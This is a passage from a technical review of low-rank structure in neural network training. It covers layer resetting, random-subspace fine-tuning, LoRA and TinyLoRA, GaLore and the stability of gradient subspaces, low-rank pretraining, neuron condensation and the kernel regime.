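Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, turned this into a theorem for networks with two layers. It assumes whitened data, more than twice as many inputs d as outputs K, a hidden layer at least as wide as the input, a small orthogonal start, squared error and full-batch gradient descent. The second layer never changes. Two rotations, which depend only on the starting weights and the first gradient, split the first layer's matrix into a small main block and three others. With p = d − 2K, one step changes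 each of the other blocks by at most the order of

η √p · √(σ₁²A²/p + σ²_{K+1})

Here σ₁ and σ_{K+1} are the largest and (K+1)th singular values of the current gradient, and A measures how far the gradient's K leading directions have turned since the start. The change is therefore small as long as the gradient stays close to rank K and its leading directions do not turn much.

Under further assumptions, which the paper supports with simulations, the per-step bound is small early in training, when the gradient has hardly changed direction, and late in training, when the gradient is shrinking. But the per-step bounds add up over a run to a constant that does not shrink with the step size. The claim that the total change outside the main block is small is based on experiments.

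In these experiments, the network had 64 inputs, 72 hidden neurons and four classes of artificial data. The main block has 16 × 8 = 128 of the 4,608 entries, or 2.8%, and it accounted for almost all of the squared change for three smooth nonlinearities. Also training the second layer made hardly any difference. The pattern held in networks with four layers too, and for ordinary classification loss on data that Xu and colleagues had not whitened. It was weaker with Adam and with Muon, an optimiser that evens out how strongly each update acts in different directions. This is expected, because neither optimiser follows the gradient itself.

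Xu and colleagues then built a narrow network around these directions. For Fashion-MNIST, a four-layer network of width 784 has 1.85 million weights, while the narrow version has about 40,000. The narrow network's test accuracy followed the full network's almost exactly when its outer factors started from the directions determined by the full network's first gradient. When they started from random values, it got stuck at a clearly worse solution. Xu and colleagues chose the training recipe to match the theory, not to reach the best accuracy, and they leave larger architectures such as transformers to later work.

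Xu and colleagues trained six four-layer networks on artificial data with 32 inputs and four classes. In each weight matrix, the 24 directions between the four strongest and four weakest turned noticeably faster with ReLU and two of its variants than with the smooth activation functions. With GELU, reducing the starting weights shrank the lesser singular values of the first gradient in proportion, but with ReLU these values stayed about as large as the leading ones however small the starting weights were.

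ReLU networks can still end up with simple weights. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2022) analyzes two-layer networks, including ReLU ones, trained on random Gaussian inputs with targets that depend on only k directions of the input. It proves that SGD with weight decay brings the first layer's weights close to the subspace spanned by those k directions. In this setting, training removes the starting weights along the other directions instead of preserving them, so the layer can be compressed to rank k.

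### Resetting one layer at a time

If a trained layer is still largely its random initialization, resetting the whole layer to its initial values might do little damage. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained networks, reset one layer to its initial values, kept the other layers at their trained values, and measured the test error without retraining.

In an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, resetting the first layer to its starting values was very damaging, but resetting any of the later layers had little effect. Replacing any layer's parameters with fresh random values from the same distribution reduced accuracy to chance. The later layers' starting values therefore matter even though training those layers matters little, because the trained layers have adapted to those values.

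The later layers became more tolerant as the networks got wider, but they were less tolerant on CIFAR-10, which is harder. The layers near the input were also the sensitive ones in VGG networks. ResNets consist of stages of blocks, and most blocks add their output to an unaltered copy of their input. The sensitive blocks were mainly the first in each stage, and many of the others tolerated even fresh random values.

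Layers that tolerate being reset one at a time generally don't tolerate being reset together. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, resetting everything above the first layer at once ruined the predictions, although about half of those layers could be reset together if alternate layers were chosen. So we can't simply count the weights in all the tolerant layers as redundant. Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets in which every block except the first in each stage was either frozen at its random initial values or left out. The table gives the test error.

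| Network and data | Normal training | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a network without most of the blocks did almost as well as the full network. On ImageNet, removing them lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by about ten points, while keeping them random and untrained lowered it by only four. So random layers can be useful if the layers around them are trained to use them. These networks were trained without weight decay or batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs), which made their errors higher than usual, but the overall pattern persisted in runs with both.

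Zhang and colleagues found no clear link in the MNIST network between a layer's tolerance and the distance its weights had moved. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, confirmed this for ResNet-18, where they reset single convolutional layers instead of whole blocks. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a score for each layer, the smallest value of

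α² · ‖θ_final − θ_start‖² / σ²

for which the training error stays below a set limit. Here α is the remaining fraction of the way from the starting weights to the final ones, and σ is the size of the random noise that the layer can bear at that point. Suppose two layers have both moved a distance of 10. One still works at α = 0.1 with noise of 0.1, and scores 100. The other needs α = 0.9 and bears noise of only 0.05, and scores 32,400. Adding up the scores of all layers ranked architectures by how well they generalise better than earlier measures did.

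A layer with a low score could have stayed near its starting weights, but it may still have moved far from them. *Layer rotation* (2018) measured how far layers turn away from their starting weights across a range of datasets, networks and training methods, and found that the networks whose layers turned furthest generalised best.

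## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Large language models go through two kinds of training, and studies have found much more redundancy in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adapts them to a narrower purpose, such as solving mathematics problems. Fine-tuning often succeeds with a tiny fraction of the usual degrees of freedom, while the clearest success so far in pretraining used 42% fewer parameters.

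### Fine-tuning along random directions

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the random-subspace experiment of Li, Farkhoor and colleagues to pretrained language models. They started from the pretrained parameters θ₀ instead of random ones.

Storing a random matrix for 1,000 directions in RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, would take 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, a chain of simple random operations that doesn't require storing the matrix. They also used one trained number per layer to scale the random change in that layer, which lowered most of the counts.

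The table shows how many trained numbers each model needed to reach 90% of its score with full fine-tuning. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP, whether two questions do. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP has about 363,000.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
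| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 90% rule is especially lenient for yes-or-no tasks. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC mean the same thing, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the restricted model needs only 76.5%, so it can meet the rule with about half of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering yes.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model and repeated the measurement every 10,000 updates. The number of directions needed for each of six tasks fell throughout pretraining, although pretraining used none of those tasks' data. Across a wide range of published models, larger ones needed fewer directions on MRPC, whereas among the materials networks trained from scratch, wider ones needed more. A better pretrained model starts closer to a solution, and a model with a lower initial loss needs fewer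 random directions. The published models also differ in their pretraining methods, so size may not be the only cause.

### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took these results as their inspiration and summarised them as showing that large trained models "reside on a low intrinsic dimension". They guessed that the change made by fine-tuning also has low rank. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

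W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the chosen rank. B starts at zero and A at random values, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. At the first step only B can change, because the gradient for A is proportional to B. The two-parameter network that starts at w = 1, v = 0 behaves the same way.

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, has 12,288 × 12,288 matrices with about 151 million entries each. An adapter of rank 4 for one of them has 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 numbers. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of the model's 96 layers, for a total of about 18.9 million trained numbers, or 0.01% of the model. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up about 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the whole model.

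On a standard set of eight language tasks, RoBERTa-Large averaged 89.0 with 0.8 million trained parameters and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. A version of its successor, DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 91.3 with 4.7 million trained parameters and 91.1 with full fine-tuning.

These results show that a low-rank change is enough for such tasks. LoRA's accuracy does not show whether unrestricted fine-tuning is confined to low-rank changes.

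### Thirteen trained numbers

Even a rank-1 adapter trains one number for every row and column of every matrix, at least 3 million in total for a model of 8 billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this lower limit with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces the trained factors with fixed ones taken from the pretrained matrix itself:

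W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the strongest r directions in which W already acts, and the matrices P are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v. Morris and colleagues used r = 2, so the change to each matrix has rank at most 2, but they trained fewer numbers than a rank-1 adapter has.

When the method trains one number per matrix, it changes each matrix by a fixed matrix multiplied by that number. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so the method would train 196 numbers, or 13 if every 16 matrices shared one. Unlike LoRA, this method keeps training in a fixed subspace of parameter space, which has 13 dimensions in the shared case. The subspace's directions come partly from the pretrained weights, so they are not purely random.

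Morris and colleagues trained these parameters by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones with correct final answers more likely. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

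The paper is inconsistent about the model and its score before training. The abstract gives the model's size as 8 billion parameters, but the main experiments use the 7B model, and another passage reports 94.7% with 13 numbers for a different model, Qwen3-8B. The text gives the score before training as 76%, but the results table lists 76.0% for the 3B model and 88.2% for the 7B model. If 88.2% is right, 13 numbers added about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised training with 13 numbers made the model worse.

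For the harder tests, which leave more room for improvement, Morris and colleagues trained the 7B model on difficult competition problems. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 (500 competition problems), and its average accuracy over six test sets that include both.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six sets | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% | 0% |
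| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2% | 77.0% | 54.4% | 95% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 54.6% | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% | 100% |

Morris and colleagues summarise the pattern as 90% of the gains with 1,000 times fewer parameters. They took the first and last rows from another paper, so small differences in how the two groups tested the models could shift the shares. The ten-point gain on MATH500 from training 13 parameters is too large to come entirely from such differences.

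### Existing ability or easy task?

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. A rival explanation is that school mathematics is simple enough for 13 numbers to capture.

The number of parameters that must be trained depends on more than the task. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five they barely improved. Larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, which would also mean that the models already contained the solutions.

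The size of the update also suggests that it draws on abilities the model already had. Its thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, about as much as a 26-character instruction. A short instruction such as "think step by step" can also improve a model's answers without containing the arithmetic needed to produce them.

The change that training has to make may well be simple, though. In *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to reason through reinforcement learning with LoRA. Five such models averaged 48.2% to 50.6% on six sets of mathematics and science questions, while models with the same starting point but all parameters trained averaged 41.6% to 48.7%. In a separate comparison, adapters of rank 4 to 64 all scored between 47.0% and 48.9%. Wang and colleagues propose that LoRA mainly teaches the model the format of a reasoned answer and leaves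 its knowledge unchanged. Their comparison with full training somewhat favours LoRA, because they report each run's best checkpoint, chosen by test score.

Reinforcement learning also provides less information than supervised training. Each attempt is marked right or wrong, which gives at most one bit. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each therefore give at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Supervised training fits the model to every token of a written solution, including choices of wording that do not matter. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is why supervised training needs larger updates.

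*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that LoRA matches full updates in reinforcement learning even at the smallest ranks. *SRPO* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from reflections on its own attempts. With rank-128 adapters, 1.3% of the parameters, the model reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on a 2024 competition. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about half a problem. The same paper cites earlier work in which LoRA fell 13% short of full fine-tuning in large-scale supervised training.

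### Where low-rank adaptation falls short

A more demanding test is to teach a model something it cannot already do. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to follow a procedure, such as booking a trip. They drew each procedure as a flowchart with decision points, generated thousands of conversations that followed it, and trained the model only on those conversations, not on the flowchart itself.

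Another language model then scored 200 new conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for carrying out the procedure correctly.

| Procedure | Model size | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | 3 billion | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Video-call support, 14 steps | 8 billion | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | 8 billion | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

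The adapted models finished nearly all their travel conversations but skipped decision points or ended too early. With GPT-4.1 as a second judge, the gaps were smaller but in the same direction.

Dennis and colleagues then measured how full fine-tuning had changed the weights. For 252 matrices in each model, they subtracted the original weights from the final ones and computed the singular values of the difference. The average effective rank was between 761 and 1,026. The 128 strongest directions, which give the best possible rank-128 approximation of the change, held only 43 to 51% of its energy. The change was therefore not low-rank, contrary to the hypothesis behind LoRA.

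The procedure may not need a high-rank change. Much of the change could be scatter from noisy steps, as in a random walk. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of random numbers would have about 21% of its energy in its top 128 directions, compared with 33% for the query matrices of the travel model. A different change of low rank might also work equally well.

In the travel results, a rank-128 adapter scored lower than a rank-32 adapter, even though it can represent every change the smaller one can. Lack of capacity cannot explain that drop, so the training settings must account for at least part of it. Dennis and colleagues used a single learning rate for LoRA and argue that another would not have helped, since the loss on unseen conversations had already reached its minimum and begun to rise. But lower loss did not mean better behaviour here. The rank-32 adapter had a lower loss than full fine-tuning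 (0.81 against 0.89) and behaved worse. The insurance result is harder to dismiss, because the higher rank helped only slightly and left the adapter far behind full fine-tuning.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proposes that LoRA fits a task well only if the LoRA rank is comparable to the number of dimensions the task requires. Too high a rank damages the model's other abilities, though less so when those abilities take up many dimensions. This rule covers both kinds of result, because under it LoRA would succeed at a change of style and fail at a long new procedure. The rule is hard to apply in advance because nobody can determine before training how many dimensions a task requires.

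### Pretraining with a projected gradient

Pretraining has no earlier training run to rely on, so every ability has to come from the training itself. GaLore, which Jiawei Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the memory this takes. Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, so its memory takes up twice as much space as the weights. GaLore keeps these averages only for a projected, smaller gradient. For each weight matrix, it repeats four operations:

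1. Compute the gradient G and find the r directions in which it acts most strongly, as the columns of a matrix U.
2. At each step, project the gradient onto these directions, which gives the smaller matrix UᵀG.
3. Run Adam on the smaller matrix, and multiply the result by U to get an update for all the weights.
4. After a fixed number of steps, compute a new U from the current gradient.

For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, Adam stores about 4.7 million numbers. With r = 128, GaLore stores about 0.9 million, including U. The weights stay at full rank, since each new U lets training change them in other directions.

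The method seems to assume that the gradient has a stable set of leading directions, which drifts slowly enough for an occasional refresh to follow it. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) tested this assumption on language models that others had pretrained with ordinary Adam and on new training runs.

Thomas measured how far apart two such sets of directions are by the angles θᵢ between them:

√(2r − 2 Σᵢ cos θᵢ)

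This distance is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and reaches its maximum, √(2r), if they are perpendicular. For r = 128, the maximum is 16. In a model with a billion parameters, the subspace moved by 97 to 99.6% of the maximum at every refresh, for ranks from 32 to 256.

### Two halves of one batch

A large movement could mean that the leading directions change quickly, or that a small sample of text cannot identify them. To separate these explanations, Thomas computed two gradients from different text at the same weights and compared their top 128 directions. The test used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly published language models.

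The two subspaces, computed from different samples at the same step, were 0.725 of the maximum distance apart, while subspaces one refresh apart during training differed by 0.742. Almost all the apparent movement was therefore disagreement between samples. After 1,000 steps, the same-step distance was lower, at 0.65, so some real movement may occur early in training.

The disagreement is close to what chance would produce. The smaller side of this model's gradient matrices has 768 dimensions, so two unrelated random subspaces of 128 dimensions would partly overlap, and their typical distance would be about 0.80 of the maximum.

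Thomas also converted the overlap into a count and found that about 39 of the 128 directions are reproducible. This count includes the overlap expected by chance, about 21 (128²/768). If some directions matched exactly and the rest were unrelated, about 25 matching directions would produce a count of 39. Thomas found that the count falls from 50 for the 70-million-parameter model to 21 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the part due to chance also falls, from 32 to 4, because the larger model is wider. With the same correction, the counts would be about 30 and 18.

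The disagreement comes from the shape of the gradient's spectrum, its list of singular values. A few to about 20 directions hold half of the energy. The remaining singular values decline smoothly, and neighbouring values near position 128 differ by only about 0.5%, so cutting the list there separates directions that are almost equally strong.

A small example shows why such a cut is unstable. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has (1, 0) as its strongest direction. If noise changes both zeros to 0.01, that direction turns by about 0.3 degrees. If the first row is instead (1.01, 0), the same noise turns it by about 32 degrees.

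If the lower part of the spectrum were only noise, averaging N gradients would shrink it by a factor of √N, so 64 gradients would reduce it to an eighth. The measured singular values shrank only about as N^(−1/4), to roughly a third. Thomas concludes that this part of the spectrum is mostly signal. Neighbouring passages of the same document have similar gradients, which could explain part of the slow decline, but most of the effect remained when Thomas shuffled the documents.

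Averaging over 64 times as much text removed only 24 to 29% of the disagreement in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In ten language models of different designs, same-step distances were between 0.67 and 0.83 of the maximum. The distance for a vision transformer was 0.53, so its leading directions were more stable.

The spike resembles the dominant subspace of classifiers, but the tail matters more for pretraining. Useful parts of the gradient lie along many directions, and the order of those directions changes from sample to sample. This result concerns individual matrices at individual steps, so it does not rule out a path through parameter space that spans few dimensions. Moving along a single direction in that space can make a full-rank change to every matrix, as happened in the grokking models.

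### Why GaLore still works

GaLore's update lowers the loss as long as the chosen directions contain a large part of the gradient's energy, even if those directions change each time. In the model with a billion parameters, they held 67 to 73% of the energy throughout training, while a random subspace of the same size would hold about 6%. The difference comes mainly from including the spike. Among the other strong directions, it makes little difference which ones are chosen.

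The unstable directions still contribute. In a short run with this model, GaLore reached a perplexity of 27.9 with 128 directions and 29.8 with 64. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a value of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If the directions beyond the reproducible core were only noise, using 64 directions instead of 128 should not have raised perplexity. This comparison comes from one run at each setting.

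Thomas then tried to stabilise the subspace by averaging it over up to 10,000 steps. The subspace still moved by 84% of the maximum at each refresh, and perplexity stayed between 21.0 and 21.4 for every averaging length.

Adam's record of squared gradients covers about 1,000 steps, but GaLore changed its directions every 160, so most of the record described directions no longer in use. LDAdam, a related optimiser, converts the record to the new directions at each refresh and also carries forward the part of the gradient that the projection discarded. It reached a better perplexity than GaLore with the same settings, averaging 18.7 compared with 22.1 over three runs each. The experiment did not separate the effects of the two changes.

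### Low-rank pretraining against full-rank pretraining

Several other methods restrict pretraining in different places. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with ordinary training on the same web text, for models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. The table shows perplexity on unseen text, where lower is better.

| Method | What it restricts | 60 million | 130 million | 350 million |
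|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 34.1 | 25.1 | 19.4 |
| GaLore | the gradient | 34.9 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| Fira | Adam's memory, but not the directions of the update | 31.1 | 23.2 | 17.4 |
| CoLA | the weights, as two thin matrices with a nonlinearity between them | 33.5 | 25.8 | 19.6 |
| SLTrain | the weights, as a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one | 35.7 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| ReLoRA | each stage of the change, as an adapter merged into the weights at intervals | 42.8 | 35.9 | 30.0 |

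GaLore and CoLA came within 3% of ordinary training at every size. ReLoRA did much worse, but Shivagunde and colleagues left out the period of ordinary training it can begin with. Fira did better than ordinary training. It applies the whole gradient and uses the low-rank memory only to scale it, so its success is not evidence about low-rank updates, though it suggests that the ordinary run was not the best possible baseline.

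Shivagunde and colleagues found that models with similar perplexity were not necessarily similar networks. When they moved in a straight line between the weights of two models trained by different methods, the loss rose steeply in between for every pair, and these barriers grew as training went on. However, they ran each method once at each size, so they could not compare two ordinary runs with different random seeds. Two such runs can also learn the same neurons in a different order, which by itself can create a barrier.

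GaLore and Fira save memory during training but leave a model of the usual size. Methods that restrict the weights also make the finished model smaller, but training with them has been harder. *LOST* (2025) noted that pretraining with low-rank weights had consistently done worse than full-rank training, and added a sparse matrix to make up the difference.

Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, trained models whose weight matrices, except for the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, were products ABᵀ throughout training. They traced earlier failures to the rescaling symmetry of such products. Scaling A up and B down by the same factor leaves ABᵀ unchanged but changes how strongly the next update acts on it.

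A product of two numbers, a and b, shows the problem. If a = b = 1 and a step raises both by 0.1, the product rises from 1 to 1.21. If a = 10 and b = 0.1, the product is also 1, but the same step raises it to 2.02. In a real model trained with AdamW, updates to the product were 10 to 30 times larger than in an ordinary model.

Their method, Spectron, first makes all the singular values of each factor's update equal, and then sets its size to

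η / (‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1)

where η is the learning rate and ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. With η = 0.1, the step for a = 10 and b = 0.1 is 0.009, and the product rises only to 1.09. Whatever the balance between the factors, the product never changes by more than η.

Janson and colleagues set the rank to a quarter of the layer's width, so a factorised square matrix of width n takes 2 × n × n/4 numbers, half as many as the full matrix. In their largest comparison, a factorised model with 454 million parameters reached the same loss on unseen text as an ordinary one with 780 million, using the same total amount of arithmetic. A factorised model of this size reached a perplexity of 12.1 when trained with Spectron and 14.6 when trained with AdamW without it.

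The smaller model uses less arithmetic per token, so it had to be trained on more text to use the same total amount. Training it also took longer, because current software runs one large matrix multiplication more efficiently than two thin ones. Janson and colleagues estimate that low-rank models could halve the cost of running a model at today's largest training budgets. That estimate extrapolates a fitted trend more than six orders of magnitude beyond their largest experiment, and it depends on a difference of 0.011 between two fitted exponents.

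The 42% saving is far below the 99.99% that fine-tuning can reach, and it is unclear whether the low-rank form itself is responsible. Janson and colleagues report that factorised models beat ordinary models with the same number of parameters. But they gave each factorised model as much training computation as a larger ordinary model, so some of its advantage may come from longer training.

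## Does a wide layer act as a narrower one while it trains?

A layer of ReLU neurons acts exactly like a narrower one when some of its neurons can be merged, like the pair with incoming weights (1, 2) and (2, 4). In general, if neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ, with length |wᵢ| along a shared direction u, and outgoing weight aᵢ, then

Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) = (Σᵢ aᵢ|wᵢ|) · ReLU(u·x)

For example, three neurons have incoming weights (0.6, 0.8), (3, 4) and (1.2, 1.6), with lengths 1, 5 and 2, and outgoing weights 2, 1 and −1.5. The products aᵢ|wᵢ| of outgoing weight and length are 2, 5 and −3, which add up to 4. On the input (1, 1), the neurons contribute 2.8 + 7 − 4.2 = 5.6. A single neuron with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and outgoing weight 4 also contributes 4 × 1.4 = 5.6, so three weights can replace the nine.

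With other nonlinearities the merger is only approximate. Doubling the input of tanh from 0.1 to 0.2 gives an output of 0.197, close to the 0.199 that exact doubling would give, but doubling it from 1 to 2 gives 0.96 instead of 1.52. For sigmoid networks, *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) describes a method that clusters the neurons of a trained layer by their incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and replaces each cluster with one representative neuron.

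### Staying merged

Together, the three neurons compute the same function as one neuron, but further training would usually separate them. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights wᵢ is proportional to its outgoing weight aᵢ, so the direction of wᵢ turns at a rate proportional to aᵢ/|wᵢ|. These ratios are 2, 0.2 and −0.75, so the first neuron's direction turns ten times as fast as the second's, and the third's turns the other way.

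Neurons that point in the same direction u stay aligned if they are balanced, meaning that aᵢ equals |wᵢ|. This follows from equations that Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* for two-layer ReLU networks trained in very small steps. For example, two balanced neurons with aᵢ = |wᵢ| = 1 and aᵢ = |wᵢ| = 2 contribute 1 and 4 times ReLU(u·x). They turn at the same speed and their contributions grow by the same percentage, so for the rest of training they match a single balanced neuron that starts with both values at √5 ≈ 2.24.

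Neurons that start with small weights come close to meeting this condition. Gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − |w|² at its initial value, as it kept w² − v² in the two-parameter network, so an imbalance that starts tiny stays tiny as the weights grow.

### Neurons that gather into groups

Random starting weights point in all directions, so neurons can merge only if training aligns them. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) use "condensation" to mean the tendency of neurons in one layer to gather into groups with similar outputs. They trained 100 ReLU neurons, with starting weights of about 0.0001, to fit a curve made of four ReLU pieces. Early in training, the active neurons' weights aligned along a few directions, and the number of directions grew as the fit improved. Neurons that output zero on every example got no gradient, so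 their weights never changed direction.

They also trained a network with one convolutional layer on MNIST, using tanh activations and initial weights of about 10⁻⁸. Its 32 filters ended up pointing in two opposite directions, and the network classified 97.6% of test images correctly. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), opposite filters of equal length produce outputs that differ only in sign, so most of the 32 filters were nearly redundant.

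Tiny starting weights favour alignment because they give neurons more time to turn before the error changes much. While the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost nothing, so the error on each example is roughly the target and stays nearly constant. Every neuron follows the same equation with the same errors, and if that equation has only a few stable directions, many neurons must end up sharing them. A neuron's turning speed depends on the ratio of its weights, not their size, but its contribution has to grow from its starting value before it affects the error. Growing from 10⁻⁸ to 1 at a constant percentage rate takes four times as long as growing from 10⁻² to 1. The longer growth also slows training, which is the main practical drawback of small starting weights.

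The activation function limits how many directions neurons gather along early in training. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, the same simplification that produced low-rank updates in networks with smooth activations, and its neurons gather along one pair of opposite directions. Neurons that use x·tanh(x), which behaves like x² near zero, gather along two pairs. A group can later split because real neurons never align perfectly.

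Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion constructed an example in which early alignment prevents a network from reaching a good final fit.

Dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step, also encourages condensation, even with starting weights of ordinary size. The remaining neurons must compensate for the missing ones, which favours groups of neurons that can replace one another. On a small curve-fitting task, a network with dropout reached a good fit much sooner than one that relied on small starting weights.

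### Critical points inherited from narrower networks

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which every slope of the loss is zero, so gradient descent stops there and slows down nearby. In 2021 Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues showed that every critical point of a narrow network gives a critical point of a wider one. For example, a neuron with outgoing weight 5 can be replaced by two copies that have the same incoming weights and outgoing weights 3 and 2, without changing the network's function. The slopes for the copies' incoming weights are three fifths and two fifths of the original slopes, which were zero, so the wider network is at a critical point too. The wider network is also condensed, since the copies' incoming weights point in the same direction.

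This could explain why the loss plateaus at similar values in networks of different widths. Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained networks of several widths to fit one curve, with 50 runs per width. The losses plateaued near the same values, but wider networks spent more of their training time at the lower ones.

The two copies can also move in ways that the single neuron cannot. When a critical point of a narrow network is carried over to a wider one, the number of directions in which the loss curves downwards can grow but never shrink. A condensed network may therefore be able to reduce its loss from a point where the narrow network that computes the same function would be stuck.

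### Very wide layers whose weights barely move

Widening a layer can also have the opposite effect, so that each neuron's weights barely change during training. Suppose m neurons each output 1 on some input, and their outgoing weights start at random as 1 or −1. The weighted sum is typically about √m in size, so a common scaling divides it by √m. Training can then raise the network's output by 1 by changing each outgoing weight by only 1/√m. This change is 0.1 for 100 neurons, 0.01 for 10,000 and 0.001 for a million.

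*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the weights change during training in ReLU networks with three hidden layers of width n, trained on 128 digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the input and output weights shrank as 1/√n, and the relative change in the weights between hidden layers shrank as 1/n. The rates differ because training moves each matrix by about the same total distance at any width, but the initial norm of a random n × n matrix grows as n, while that of the input or output matrix grows only as √n. Going from width 100 to width 10,000 cuts the relative change tenfold in the input and output weights and a hundredfold in the hidden ones.

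When the weights θ stay this close to their starting values θ₀, a linear approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to every weight. These slopes are the features of a linear model, and they stay as they were at random initialization throughout training. The output is linear in the weights but not in the input x. Training on one example changes the prediction for another in proportion to the dot product of their lists of slopes. This dot product is called the neural tangent kernel, so researchers call this the kernel regime. Lee and colleagues proved that, for learning rates below a threshold, the network's training path approaches that of the linear model as width grows. The approximation also matched a wide residual network in their experiments.

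A layer in this regime does not act as a narrower one, because its neurons stay close to their original random directions and so form no groups that could be merged. The linear model does restrict training in another way, since gradient descent can move the weights only along combinations of the gradients of each output on each training example. A network with ten outputs and 128 training images can therefore move in at most 1,280 independent directions, however many weights it has. With all 60,000 MNIST training images the limit rises to 600,000, which restricts only networks with more weights than that.

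Both regimes could therefore explain measurements such as the nearly constant intrinsic dimension of MNIST networks of different widths. The wide layers may act as narrow ones, or the networks may act as linear models whose features hardly depend on width.

### Scalings that let wide layers learn features

If the sum of neurons is divided by m instead of √m, each outgoing weight must change by 1 to raise the output by 1, whatever the width. The output also starts near zero, at about 1/√m. *Experiments with Rich Regime Training for Deep Learning* (2021) attributes the difference between the two regimes to this choice of scale and cites evidence that practical networks usually move too far from their starting weights for the kernel picture to hold.

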